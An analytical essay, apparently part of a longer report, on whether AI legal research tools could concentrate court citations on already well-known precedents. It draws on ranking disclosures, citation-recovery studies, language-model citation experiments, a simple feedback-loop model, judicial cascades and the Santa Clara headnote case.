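The Irish experiment is also the best available evidence on AI tools, though only by analogy. A shortage of time and a convenient summary seem to have mattered in the High Court, and AI research tools offer such summaries on demand. Thompson and colleagues note that the legal database vLex was already using language models to summarise judgments in 2023. If judges' wording moved towards articles by law students on a website that warns readers not to rely on it for legal advice, it could well move towards polished text in a professional database.

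AI tools could influence appellate courts even though Wikipedia did not. Thompson and colleagues think that professional norms against citing Wikipedia helped keep it out of those courts, and no such norm applies to the AI features of a database that the court pays for.

Other differences point the other way. Wikipedia covered almost no Irish cases, so the 77 decisions that got an article had a rare advantage. An AI tool can summarize every decision in its database. If all the summaries are equally good, they give no decision an advantage, and the remaining influence is which decisions the tool displays. The experiment did not test that influence, because Wikipedia does not rank precedents in response to a judge's legal question.

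The decisions that received articles were also a random half of the sample, which made the experiment convincing but meant that the articles did not favour decisions courts already cited often. Articles about obscure decisions could have spread citations more widely. The trial shows that exposure can change what judges cite, but whether citations become more concentrated or more spread out depends on which decisions get the exposure.

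The researchers also did not measure what the extra citations replaced. If a judge cited a decision from Wikipedia in addition to those they would have cited anyway, no other decision lost a citation. If the judge cited it instead of another decision on the same point, the lost citation would usually have belonged to a decision outside the sample, because the two decisions in each pair dealt with different topics. The follow-up of about seven months was also too short to show whether new citations attracted more citations in turn.

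### The same dispute in science

Scientists have argued about search tools and citation for almost two decades. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported that citations became concentrated on fewer articles as journals went online. A year later, Larivière and colleagues found that citations across the sciences had been growing less concentrated. Both findings could be true if online access pushed towards concentration while something else, such as the growing number of papers and authors, pushed harder in the opposite direction. An overall trend can't isolate the effect of one technology, whether the citations are in scientific papers or court decisions.

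Before the Irish trial, Thompson ran a similar experiment in science, using new Wikipedia articles on chemistry. According to MIT CSAIL, the articles changed how the scientific literature discussed their topics and increased citations to the papers they listed as references.

The best data so far suggest that AI search broadens what people read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They compared readers who arrived from Bing, before and after Microsoft added an AI chat tool to it in February 2023, with readers who arrived from Google. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than expected from the comparison with Google. The documents they opened were 0.18 years newer at the median and had fewer existing citations.

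The researchers then asked whether authors also cited differently. They identified authors who had begun to write with language models from statistical traces in their abstracts, and compared their references with those of similar authors who showed no such traces. After adopting the models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books. Their references were 0.379 years younger on average and had 2.34% lower citation impact. Citation impact should have risen if AI had been leading these authors to cite more classic works.

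A fall of 2.34% is small, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their method detects AI help with writing, and someone who uses a model to polish an abstract may have found the references by other means. People may also adopt a new tool just as they move into an unfamiliar field with newer literature. The reading data avoid some of these problems, but they cover everyone who came from Bing, including people who never opened the chat tool. The papers run only to June 2024, before research tools that search and read at length on their own became common.

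Judges and scientists also have different reasons to cite. A scientist gains from finding a recent paper that rivals have missed, whereas a trial judge who wants to avoid reversal gains from citing a decision that the appeals court already accepts. The same tool could therefore lead both to read more widely but change what only one of them cites. Even so, the first large measurement in a neighbouring field found that citations broadened slightly, which weighs against assuming that AI search must narrow what people cite.

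### Before and after AI in the courts

No published study appears to have compared what courts cited before and after AI research tools arrived. The last step from the Irish experiment to the suspected feedback loop is therefore an inference. Nobody has yet shown that an AI tool changed which precedents judges cite, whether by narrowing or widening the set.

Research on AI and the courts has begun with filings instead. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, along with 12,842 complaints by people who represented themselves, to ask whether generative AI has changed who sues, what their complaints look like and what happens to their cases. Citations in judgments are a separate but related question. If easier drafting brings more cases to the trial courts, judges there will have less time for each one, and of the three Irish courts,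 the busiest was the one where a convenient summary made a difference.

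## Do AI tools favour decisions that are already well known?

The Irish trial left open which decisions AI search would show judges. A tool could favour decisions that courts already cite often for four reasons. Its ranking formula may directly place decisions with more citations higher. Its designers may have trained or tested it on data that count a decision as relevant only if a court cited it. The language model that writes the answer may contain more information about famous cases than obscure ones. The model may also keep selecting the same few decisions from the search results.

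Vendors have disclosed a little about the first point. Evidence on the other three comes mostly from researchers' tests of experimental systems or general chatbots, not of the products courts pay for.

### Citations in the ranking formula

*The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) collects what the providers of six American legal databases revealed about their formulas in help pages, promotional material and emails.

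| Database | What the provider disclosed |
|---|---|
| Westlaw | Uses its citator's citation network, headnotes, subject headings and records of what users opened |
| Lexis Advance | Boosts prominent decisions ("landmarkness") and recent ones |
| Ravel | Looks at how many cases cite a decision, and which ones |
| Casetext | Combines citation count with keyword frequency, date and jurisdiction |
| Google Scholar | Considers how often and how recently others have cited a document |
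| Fastcase | Lets users see the ranking factors and change their weights |

Five of the six providers acknowledged giving some weight to prominence, but none disclosed how much. Researchers inferred from Google Scholar's results that citation counts mattered most in its rankings. The disclosures are also old. According to the ABA Journal's *Results may vary in legal research databases*, every provider has changed its algorithm since Mart gathered the search results in 2015.

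*Case law retrieval* (Locke and Zuccon, 2022) lists citations among the standard inputs to ranking in commercial legal search products, together with the court, the user's jurisdiction and past searches. The AI versions of these products therefore probably still favour often-cited decisions.

Past searches could create a faster feedback loop than citations do. Westlaw has used records of users' queries to train its ranking, and Locke and Zuccon suggest that large vendors may show similar cases to people who ask similar questions. A decision that many lawyers open this week could then rank higher next week, before any court has cited it in a new judgment.

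*Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a research prototype for American copyright disputes that scores decisions partly by court level and partly by PageRank, a measure in which a citation counts for more if it comes from a decision that is itself heavily cited. Users set the weight of each factor. The system can also fetch decisions that the top results cite and pass them to the language model, so well-connected precedents can appear even if the first search missed them. The designers acknowledge that PageRank undervalues new law. One 2023 decision that most legal scholars consider highly significant was too recent to have collected many citations. A boost for recent decisions, like the one Lexis disclosed, would partly correct this.

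### When "relevant" means "cited"

Developers need examples of correct answers to train or test a search tool. Lawyers charge a lot to assess the relevance of thousands of decisions, so researchers often take a finished judgment, hide its citations and have the system recover them. AutoLAW was an extreme case of training on citations because it learned only from the most cited passages.

Locke and Zuccon object to testing a system against the decisions that courts cited, because a court may cite a decision for many reasons and may leave out others that are just as relevant. Courts in Australia and the United Kingdom discourage lawyers from citing every decision on a point. The test gives a system marks for suggesting whatever courts usually cite and takes marks away for finding a better decision that the judge missed.

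Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how well a search system can score using popularity alone. They used 1.84 million US federal opinions and 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In the American test, the query was a passage from an opinion with its main citation removed. In the European test, the query was the facts of a case, and the system had to find the earlier judgments that the Court had cited.

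The researchers started with an ordinary text search, which scores the words that a query and a decision share. They then added citation context, the passages in which other cases describe a decision when they cite it. One European query concerned a Polish defendant held for a long time before trial on charges of belonging to an armed gang. A leading precedent, *Ilijkov v. Bulgaria*, concerned customs fraud, so its facts shared few words with the query. But a 2006 judgment had cited *Ilijkov* in a passage about reasonable suspicion and the severity of the sentence, and that passage matched the query.

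Citation context can make a system look better than it is. A heavily cited decision is more likely to be a correct answer on this kind of test whatever the query is about, so some of the improvement may come from popularity. The system may also use information that wasn't available at the time, such as a passage from 2020 that helps it find precedents for a 2018 case.

Liu and colleagues addressed the first problem by building comparison systems that used citation counts but not the text of the citing passages. They addressed the second by using only citing cases from before the test period. The table shows the percentage of the cited European judgments that each system found.

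| System | In the top 100 results | In the top 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| Citation counts only | 15.07 | 39.19 |
| Text search | 29.47 | 62.31 |
| Text search and citation counts | 35.58 | 70.89 |
| Text search and citation context | 51.03 | 79.56 |

The counts-only system did not use the query, but its top thousand results still contained 39% of the right answers. A random thousand would have contained under 10%. Adding counts to the text search improved it by 8.6 points, about half of the 17.3 points gained by adding citation context.

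Counts helped the system include relevant judgments somewhere in a list of a thousand results, but judges don't read that many. In the top hundred, counts produced only 28% of the improvement. On a measure that gives more credit for relevant decisions near the top of the list, adding counts lowered the text search's score from 10.07 to 8.97.

Passages dated on or after the day of the query case mattered less than popularity. When Liu and colleagues lifted the date limit on a separate set of European cases from 2015 to 2017, citation context beat text search by 18.1 points, and these passages accounted for 2.7 points, or 14.9%, of that gain. The 14.9% and the 50% for popularity come from different cases and comparisons, so they can't be added together.

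The American results were different. Ranking by citation counts alone put only about 9% of the right answers in the top thousand results, compared with about 55% for text search. The researchers tried 51 settings for combining the two, and the best one on their practice queries gave citation counts no weight, although it beat the runner-up by just one query in 2,000. Citation context still raised the share of right answers from 54.1% to 70.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the collections may explain the difference, since the European one is small and dense with citations. In the American collection, which has 1.84 million opinions on every federal subject, a decision's total citations are a poor guide to whether it answers a particular question.

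*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports a similar result in science. Adding citation counts to a system that suggests references for review articles generally made it find fewer of the correct papers. A designer who cares only about accuracy might therefore leave citation counts out. This weakens the simplest explanation of how the loop starts, which is that AI tools favour well-known decisions because they use citation counts.

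But citation context can bring popularity back in without a separate citation count. In the European system, each decision's context score was a sum:

context score = total match between the query and every earlier passage that cites the decision

A decision with 200 citing passages has many more chances to match than one with two, and a decision that nobody has cited scores zero for context. The system then ranked decisions separately by text and by context, and added 1/(30 + rank) from each list. If an uncited decision ranks first for text and its absence from the context list adds nothing, it scores 1/31, or about 0.032. A cited decision that ranks first for context but only 100th for text scores 1/31 + 1/130, or about 0.040, and so ranks higher overall.

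This may often be the right result, as it was for *Ilijkov*. Still, new and overlooked decisions start at a disadvantage unrelated to their reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a system built to recover citations can inherit courts' preference for well-cited and higher-court cases.

### What language models remember

The classic evidence that a case's prominence in the training text affects a model's answers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as whether a case existed, who wrote the opinion and what the court decided. The models could not look anything up. Their error rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2.

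Across court levels, models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on trial court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they made fewer errors on prominent ones, as measured by PageRank, and for three of the four models the error rate dropped sharply above roughly the 90th percentile of prominence. They also did better on cases from 1953 to 1969 than on very old or very new ones. Of the individual courts, the models did worst on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., even though lawyers regard it as one of the most influential, so prominence did not explain everything. Dahl and colleagues warned of a legal "monoculture", in which users would receive information from only a limited set of judicial sources.

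The test named each case and measured how accurately models described it, so it doesn't show which cases they would suggest. A model that describes a landmark case accurately may still recommend a different one.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, came closer to testing what AI tools suggest. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and collected more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had itself been cited over 500 times. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. The GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, so the trend did not continue in the newest models, but chatbots are no longer limited to landmark cases.

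A median of 105 citations is still high compared with the average of about nine in the network of five million American cases discussed earlier. But the cases cited in lawyers' briefs would also have a high median, because a decision with 200 citations appears in 100 times as many documents as a decision with two. We can't tell whether the models favour well-known cases more than lawyers do without the same figure for documents that lawyers wrote unaided.

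A model's memory of cases from its training should matter less when a research product supplies the text of each decision than when a judge or clerk asks a public chatbot that answers without searching. But even in a research product, the model may generate the search terms, and its memory of the leading cases could influence them.

### Ten papers out of thirty

After a search, the model has to leave most of the results out of its answer. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues isolated this step in an experiment that used scientific papers instead of court decisions (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, August 2026).

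The researchers chose 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Every paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure work and classics. Each of eleven models received 120 prompts, half asking for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Every prompt included 30 papers drawn at random, and the model could cite at most 10. The prompts showed the real titles and abstracts, but the researchers had invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and removed the journals and citation counts.

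For comparison, a computer picked the same number of papers at random from the same panels, as a model with no preferences would. Some papers were still picked more often by chance, so the most-picked 10% of papers received 15.6% of the picks rather than 10%.

| Model | Top-decile share (%) | Papers never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8 | 18 |
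| GPT-5 mini | 28.5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 15.6 | 0 |

Each paper appeared in about 30 panels on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited its twelve most-cited papers about 30 times each, so it must have cited them almost every time they appeared. There were 20 papers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited.

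The models also favoured similar papers. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much more or less often each model cited each paper than chance would predict. The average correlation between models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for random noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. This is a monoculture, in which many users depend on very similar systems and so share those systems' preferences and errors.

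Using several models therefore helped less than one might expect. Dividing the prompts equally among all eleven left 72% of the average model's excess concentration, meaning the concentration above what choosing without preference would produce. The best mixture the researchers could find left about 55%. Most of that improvement came from dropping the most concentrated models, since the least concentrated model alone left 60%.

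The preference came mainly from the content of the abstracts. In the researchers' tests, rewording the titles and abstracts hardly changed which papers GPT-5 mini favoured, but when they moved an abstract to another paper's record, the preference moved with it. The models tended to favour work on core methods and theory over applied work.

Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where this preference comes from. Models may have learned from their training text which kinds of paper scientists cite, or they may apply similar criteria for how a citable abstract should read. In legal search, either tendency would concentrate citations on a few decisions, but only the first would necessarily favour decisions that were already popular.

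### Would the same thing happen with precedents?

The researchers gave the same task to eight experts in the field. The experts' combined top-decile share was 18.9%, almost the same as the 18.7% expected by chance on the same prompts. This suggests the models were not simply picking out the most relevant papers. But the experts completed only 53 of the 120 prompts, and one expert did 41 of those. Pooling the experts' choices can also hide individual preferences, though the result held when the researchers left out that expert.

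In trials without the limit of ten citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no more concentration than chance. Legal research tools have a similar limit, because a short answer has room for only a handful of decisions. A tool that listed every relevant decision would leave the selection to the judge, who might then read only the first few.

The choice of prompts makes the results harder to apply to law. All 120 prompts concerned one subject and asked for one of two kinds of essay, so a model could use the same favourites repeatedly without giving a bad answer. But a judge needs different precedents for a question about student loans than for one about police searches. Shared preferences would matter most for interchangeable precedents, such as those that state a standard of review.

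The experiment also did not create a feedback loop, because every panel was drawn at random and a citation never made a paper more likely to appear again. In a longer version, eight models went through twelve rounds, and the papers they wrote in each round joined the collection for the next. The average rate at which the models cited the original papers they saw rose from 33% to 63%. But the original papers became so rare in the panels that their share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%.

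### Six databases that hardly agreed

Legal search products once returned very different cases for the same search. Mart's team ran fifty searches in all six databases, limiting each search to published decisions from the same court or courts so that the collections were nearly identical. They compared the first ten results from each search, 3,000 in total. On average, about 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, 25% in two, 15% in three and 9.5% in four.

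Mart's figure for cases found in all six databases is unclear. According to the article's introduction and the ABA Journal summary, it is about 7%. The results section gives slightly under 7% "in five databases and in six", which could mean the two groups together. The other categories add up to 89.5%, leaving about 10.5% for both groups. That would fit 7% in six databases and 3.5% in five, but these are rounded averages, so they can't confirm which reading is right. On either reading, no more than about 7% of cases appeared in all six.

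Most of these products favoured prominent decisions in some way, but their results still differed. Favouring well-cited decisions is therefore not enough to make search results alike, at least when companies build the rest of their formulas separately.

Some of the variety arose because products returned irrelevant cases. Mart's research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's top ten results relevant and 57% of Lexis Advance's, but only about 40% to 45% of the other four products'. If every product improved, their results might overlap more because they had all found the right cases, so an increase in agreement since 2015 would not by itself be evidence of harmful monoculture.

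Results also changed over time within the same product. Mart ran one search about the right to receive information in 2013 and again in 2016. Lexis Advance kept three of its original ten cases and Fastcase kept none, even though most of the new results were already in the databases in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same cases in a different order.

### Do AI products agree more now?

The evidence on current products is indirect. If several of them use similar language models to choose from search results, the citation experiment is a reason to expect more agreement than Mart found. But every model in that experiment chose from the same panels. Legal products have their own headnotes, rankings and user records, so their models may choose from different decisions. If two searches each fetch 30 decisions but have only ten in common, similar models can agree only on those ten.

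In *Place Matters* (2025), researchers asked three language models to name the most relevant law for everyday legal problems in several places, including London and Los Angeles. All three named the same law about 40% of the time but agreed on the specific provision 8% of the time. Only 1.4% of the answers were court decisions, so the result is weak evidence about precedents. Agreement on statutes may also not carry over to cases, since a problem can have one obvious statute but dozens of suitable cases.

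Repeating Mart's fifty searches on current AI products would show whether their answers cite more of the same decisions. To find out why, researchers would also need to give each product's language model the same search results. If the answers then became much more alike, differences between the retrieval systems had been producing some of the variety, which could shrink as companies merge. LexisNexis announced in June 2017 that it had bought Ravel, so two of Mart's six databases already belonged to one company.

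## When does a small lead in citations become permanent?

A tool can favour well-cited decisions without making their lead permanent, because judges and lawyers who search in other ways keep citing other decisions. Whether the lead lasts depends on how many citations come from the tool's results and how strongly the tool favours the most-cited decision. A small model of the feedback loop illustrates how these two factors interact, but nobody has measured its parameters in a court.

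### Two equally good decisions

Suppose two decisions support the same point equally well, and the first holds a share *x* of past citations. A fraction *L* of new citations follows the retrieval tool. The rest come from independent research and split evenly. If the tool shows each decision in proportion to its past citations, the first decision can expect this share of the next round:

next share = *Lx* + (1 − *L*)/2

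Each round multiplies the lead by *L*, so any lead fades if *L* is below 1. With *L* at 0.8, a 60% share becomes 58% in the next round and about 56% in the one after.

Now suppose the tool over-weights the leader and shows the first decision with this probability:

*x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

A decision with 60% of past citations now gets 69% of the tool's recommendations. With *L* still at 0.8, its share of citations rises to 65%, then 72%, 80% and 85%. It doesn't reach 100%, because independent researchers keep citing the other decision. Once *L* exceeds 0.5, an even split is unstable and the shares settle at:

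0.5 ± √((*L* − 0.5)/2)

At *L* = 0.8, the citations split about 89% to 11%. At *L* = 0.4, the formula has no solution, and the citations return to an even split.

A third kind of tool names only the leading decision. The table shows where the leader's share ends up under each rule.

| Citations that follow the tool (*L*) | Shown in proportion | Leader over-weighted | Only the leader shown |
|---|---|---|---|
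| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 89% | 90% |

### Why the starting lead matters less

Near an even split, the squared formula roughly doubles a lead. For example, a decision with 51% of past citations gets 52% of the recommendations. But only a fraction *L* of new citations follows those recommendations, so the next lead is about 2*L* times the last one. The lead grows if *L* is above one half and shrinks if *L* is below one half. A cubed formula would triple a small lead and lower the threshold to one third. Keeping the split even therefore takes more independent research when the ranking favors the leading decision more strongly.

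The size of the starting lead mostly affects how long citation shares take to settle. At *L* = 0.8, a decision that starts with 55% of citations passes 85% after six rounds, and one that starts with 51% passes it after nine. Both end at 89%. At *L* = 0.4, even a decision that starts with 90% falls to about 60% after three rounds. When an even split is unstable, as at *L* = 0.8, the decision that starts ahead ends up with most of the citations, and a few chance citations could be enough to put it ahead.

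In the model, the tool counts only citations from the latest round. Many tools count every citation a decision has ever received, which makes change much slower. With proportional display and *L* at 0.8, a 60/40 lead among 100 citations would shrink to 55/45 only when the total reached about 3,200. So even a lead that is certain to fade in theory could last longer than a judge's career.

Surveys of AI use don't reveal *L*, because they don't measure how often users follow a tool's suggestions or how many of its citations reach judges through clerks and briefs.

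### Increasing returns

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the same kind of process in markets where buyers choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Random early events can lock the economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the most efficient and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse. Lawyers have a similar reason to argue under the test they expect most judges to apply.

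A precedent can become more useful as more courts adopt it, although its reasoning doesn't improve with each citation the way Arthur's technologies improve with use. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, gives the example of railway track, where a gauge is worth more to each railway if connecting lines also use it. Similarly, a legal test that many courts have applied gives lawyers more examples from which to predict the next result. Some concentration of citations is therefore beneficial because it gives courts a common rule, even if another rule would have served equally well.

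Mathematicians describe such processes with a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then returns it with another of the same colour. This is the proportional model with *L* = 1, where no independent research pulls the shares back to even and early draws have a lasting influence. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes how monopoly emerges as the feedback becomes steeper than proportional.

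Scientific citations seem to be slightly steeper than that. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports exponents of about 1.25 for scientific papers and patents, so a paper with twice as many citations gains new ones about 2.4 times as fast. Because these exponents describe all citing habits together, they correspond roughly to *L* multiplied by the steepness of the ranking, and the threshold for that product is 1. Part of the measured advantage may come from merit, though, since better papers also collect more citations.

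### Shoppers, physicists and web pages

The closest test of the model comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests products or songs. Earlier simulations had found that feedback loops in these systems amplify popularity bias and make users more alike. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect was generally stronger for users in a minority group. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that the loop also led some users to choose things that suited them less well.

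In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied the adoption rate, which works like *L*. It is the probability that a shopper picks from the 20 recommended items instead of choosing alone. They started from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and simulated two further years of shopping with eight recommendation algorithms, retraining each one every month on the simulated purchases. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few account for almost all sales.

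With an algorithm called SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. Another algorithm, ItemKNN, sent more purchases to less popular items. In a second set of simulations, based on music listening, the adoption rate made much less difference to overall concentration. Where concentration grew over time, it began to level off, as it does in the two-decision model.

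Even when choosing alone, however, their simulated shoppers leaned toward popular and familiar items. Of the items they considered, 40% were generally popular, 40% came from their own past purchases, and only 20% were random items they had never bought. The assumption that independent research splits evenly between two decisions may also be unrealistic, because a lawyer who avoids AI may still copy a citation from the last judgment on the point.

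*Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2014) estimated how common such copying is in physics. About 65% of the references in an average paper also appeared in the reference lists of other papers it cited. Some authors may have found those references independently, so 65% is an upper estimate of copying. If 65% of independent legal citations were made in proportion to past citations, the threshold for *L* in the over-weighted model would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. In physics, citations to most papers levelled off, but papers with more than about 600 to 1,000 citations were still gaining them steadily after 25 years.

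Evidence from web search suggests the opposite. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) calculated that traffic should rise with the number of links raised to the power of about 1.8, because pages with more links rank higher and people mostly click the top results. But when they measured 28,164 sites, traffic rose less than in proportion to links.

The explanation was that a specific query matches only a few pages, and the most famous pages are usually not among them. Legal questions are often specific too, so even the most cited decision in the network may not appear in most searches. This protects obscure decisions on unusual points. It helps much less when competing decisions match the same query, as in the two-decision model and in routine questions such as the standard of review.

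Popularity ranking can even help a minority view. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) presents a model in which, other things being equal, a message can attract more traffic if fewer websites carry it, because its readers gather on those few sites and push them up the ranking. Similarly, one decision that gets all the citations for a minority rule could outrank each of ten decisions that share the citations for the majority rule.

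### When courts follow courts

Courts can also follow one another without a search engine. In a cascade, each court gives earlier courts' decisions more weight than its own reading of the law.

Suppose each court's own reading is right 70% of the time, and a court follows that reading unless the earlier decisions outweigh it. If the first two courts agree, the third will join them even if its own reading differs, because two readings outweigh one. Every later court is in the same position. The first two courts are both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again, so about 16% of sequences end with every later court following a mistake. The later courts' own readings would together be enough to correct the mistake, but their decisions no longer reveal those readings.

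*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies this idea to appeals courts that each have private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information. The paper's example is a law whose basic provision six federal courts of appeals had upheld before the US Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. A cascade could explain the six rulings, but the courts could also have agreed independently.

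The legal scholar Eric Talley examined precedential cascades in the same year and was more sceptical. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), he argued that the conditions for a cascade are highly restrictive, partly because judges publish reasons as well as results. A later court can see when two earlier courts agreed for a bad reason, or when the second merely followed the first.

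AI summaries could weaken this safeguard. In the models that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes, a cascade of beliefs can start if people report only which side they favour, but not if they pass on exactly how confident they are. A tool that reduces a 40-page opinion to a one-sentence holding leaves out much of the information Talley relied on. A tool that shows the reasoning, and points out when one court simply adopted another's, would strengthen the safeguard.

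Judges sometimes give weight to the number of earlier decisions even when no software is involved. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* (2023), the Connecticut judge Thomas Moukawsher criticized rulings on whether Covid-19 had physically damaged insured property. He wrote that the first courts to rule had left important distinctions unaddressed, and that others joined them by citing the number of decisions instead of the reasoning. The essay is one judge's opinion, and the majority may have been right about the insurance contracts, but a cascade depends on the habit he describes.

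### What litigation puts in the way

The two-decision model leaves out the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find what the other side missed. That search lowers *L*, but only where the choice of precedent affects who wins. If two decisions state the same rule, neither side gains by objecting to the more famous one. The adversarial process is therefore better at protecting competing rules than at keeping citations spread across decisions that state the same rule.

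Even when competing rules exist, lawyers may not press the conflict. *The Limits of Procedure*, an essay on voting rights cases, describes how litigation strategy and procedural rules can discourage or prevent parties from arguing forcefully that an appeals court's precedent conflicts with the Supreme Court's. AI could make contrary authority easier to find, since a lawyer can ask for it directly. But it could also weaken the check that opposing lawyers provide if both sides rely on similar tools.

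Appeals correct some mistakes, but only if a party appeals and a higher court agrees to hear the case. Daughety and Reinganum argue that mistaken cascades can last because the US Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree. If AI tools led lower courts to agree more often, they would remove some of the disagreements that prompt review.

Aging may be the strongest force keeping a small lead in citations from becoming permanent. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, studied 114,777 citations that American state supreme courts made in 2003 and 102,555 from 2019. In both years, citations fell by a roughly constant proportion with each additional year of a precedent's age. An earlier study of California's supreme court, which they cite, found that the chance of citation halved about every seven years, or fell by about 9% a year.

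Ageing can stop a lead in citations from growing indefinitely. *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* measured how steeply the rate of new citations rises with existing citations in a network of physics papers. After accounting for age, it found an exponent of 1.14, which is high enough for leaders to pull away. Without that adjustment the exponent was 0.85, because older papers had more citations but were losing their appeal.

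Ageing reduces a leading decision's advantage only if there is a younger rival. Two decisions from the same year lose citations at the same rate, so the split between them doesn't change. A younger decision may also repeat the leader's test and take over its position, in which case courts cite a new decision but apply the same rule. New decisions also need early attention. Chang and Miller followed decisions from 2003 for about 15 years and found that 10% were never cited, and that those still uncited after seven years were likely to stay uncited. A tool that ranks by lifetime citations would make early citations harder to get, unless it also boosted recent decisions.

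Equally apt decisions may also be rare, since most differ in their facts, court or date. Suppose independent researchers choose the first decision only 30% of the time. With *L* at 0.8 and the leader over-weighted, the first decision ends up with about 83% of citations if it starts with more than roughly 57%. If it starts with less, it falls to about 6%. A starting lead can therefore keep the worse decision ahead, though even a large lead would eventually disappear if only 10% of independent researchers chose that decision.

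A tool that compares facts carefully could help judges see which of two precedents fits better, which would make real ties less common. Short summaries could have the opposite effect, because two decisions with different facts can look identical when each is reduced to a sentence about the same rule. A judge who can't see the difference has little reason to choose the lower-ranked one.

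## How do mistakes in case law survive and spread?

A feedback loop can spread a bad precedent as easily as a good one, because neither citation counts nor similar wording shows whether a decision is sound. How far a mistake spreads depends largely on its type, since a different check applies to each type.

| Error | How it gets into a judgment | What normally catches it | Once a court has cited it |
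|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | A language model makes up a case and nobody looks it up | A database search | Still easy to catch, because the search still finds nothing |
| Real decision, misdescribed | A summary or hasty reading gets the ruling wrong | Reading the decision | Harder, because later courts may repeat the description |
| Decision that is no longer good law | The researcher misses a later ruling or statute | A citator | About as easy, if the citator has recorded the change |
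| Real decision, wrongly reasoned | The deciding judge makes a mistake of law or fact | An appeal, or criticism from later courts | Much harder, because other judges now have a reason to follow it |

Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free database of American court records, recommends much the same checks for invented, misdescribed and outdated cases. A wrongly reasoned decision is different because the citation to it can be accurate.

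### A headnote that outgrew its decision

The best-known misdescribed decision in American law, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), predates AI search by more than a century. In that case, a railroad challenged its California property taxes. It argued that the state taxed railroads more heavily than individuals and so violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. The argument worked only if a corporation counted as a person.

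The US Supreme Court ruled for the railroad without deciding whether the clause covered corporations. The tax failed because state officials had included the fences along the track in their assessment, although California law left fences for the counties to assess. But before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had said that the Court did not want to hear argument on that question, because all the justices thought the clause did cover corporations. The Court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, printed the remark ahead of the opinion and put the point first in the headnote.

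Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*, the Court wrote that corporations were persons under the clause and that *Santa Clara* had "so held". The page it cited contains Waite's remark, not the opinion. After that, lawyers could cite a real Supreme Court opinion for the rule. Anyone who went back to *Santa Clara* could still find the mistake, but finding it no longer changed the law. Justice Hugo Black in 1938 and Justice William Douglas in 1949 objected that the Court had never properly justified the rule, but neither persuaded a majority.

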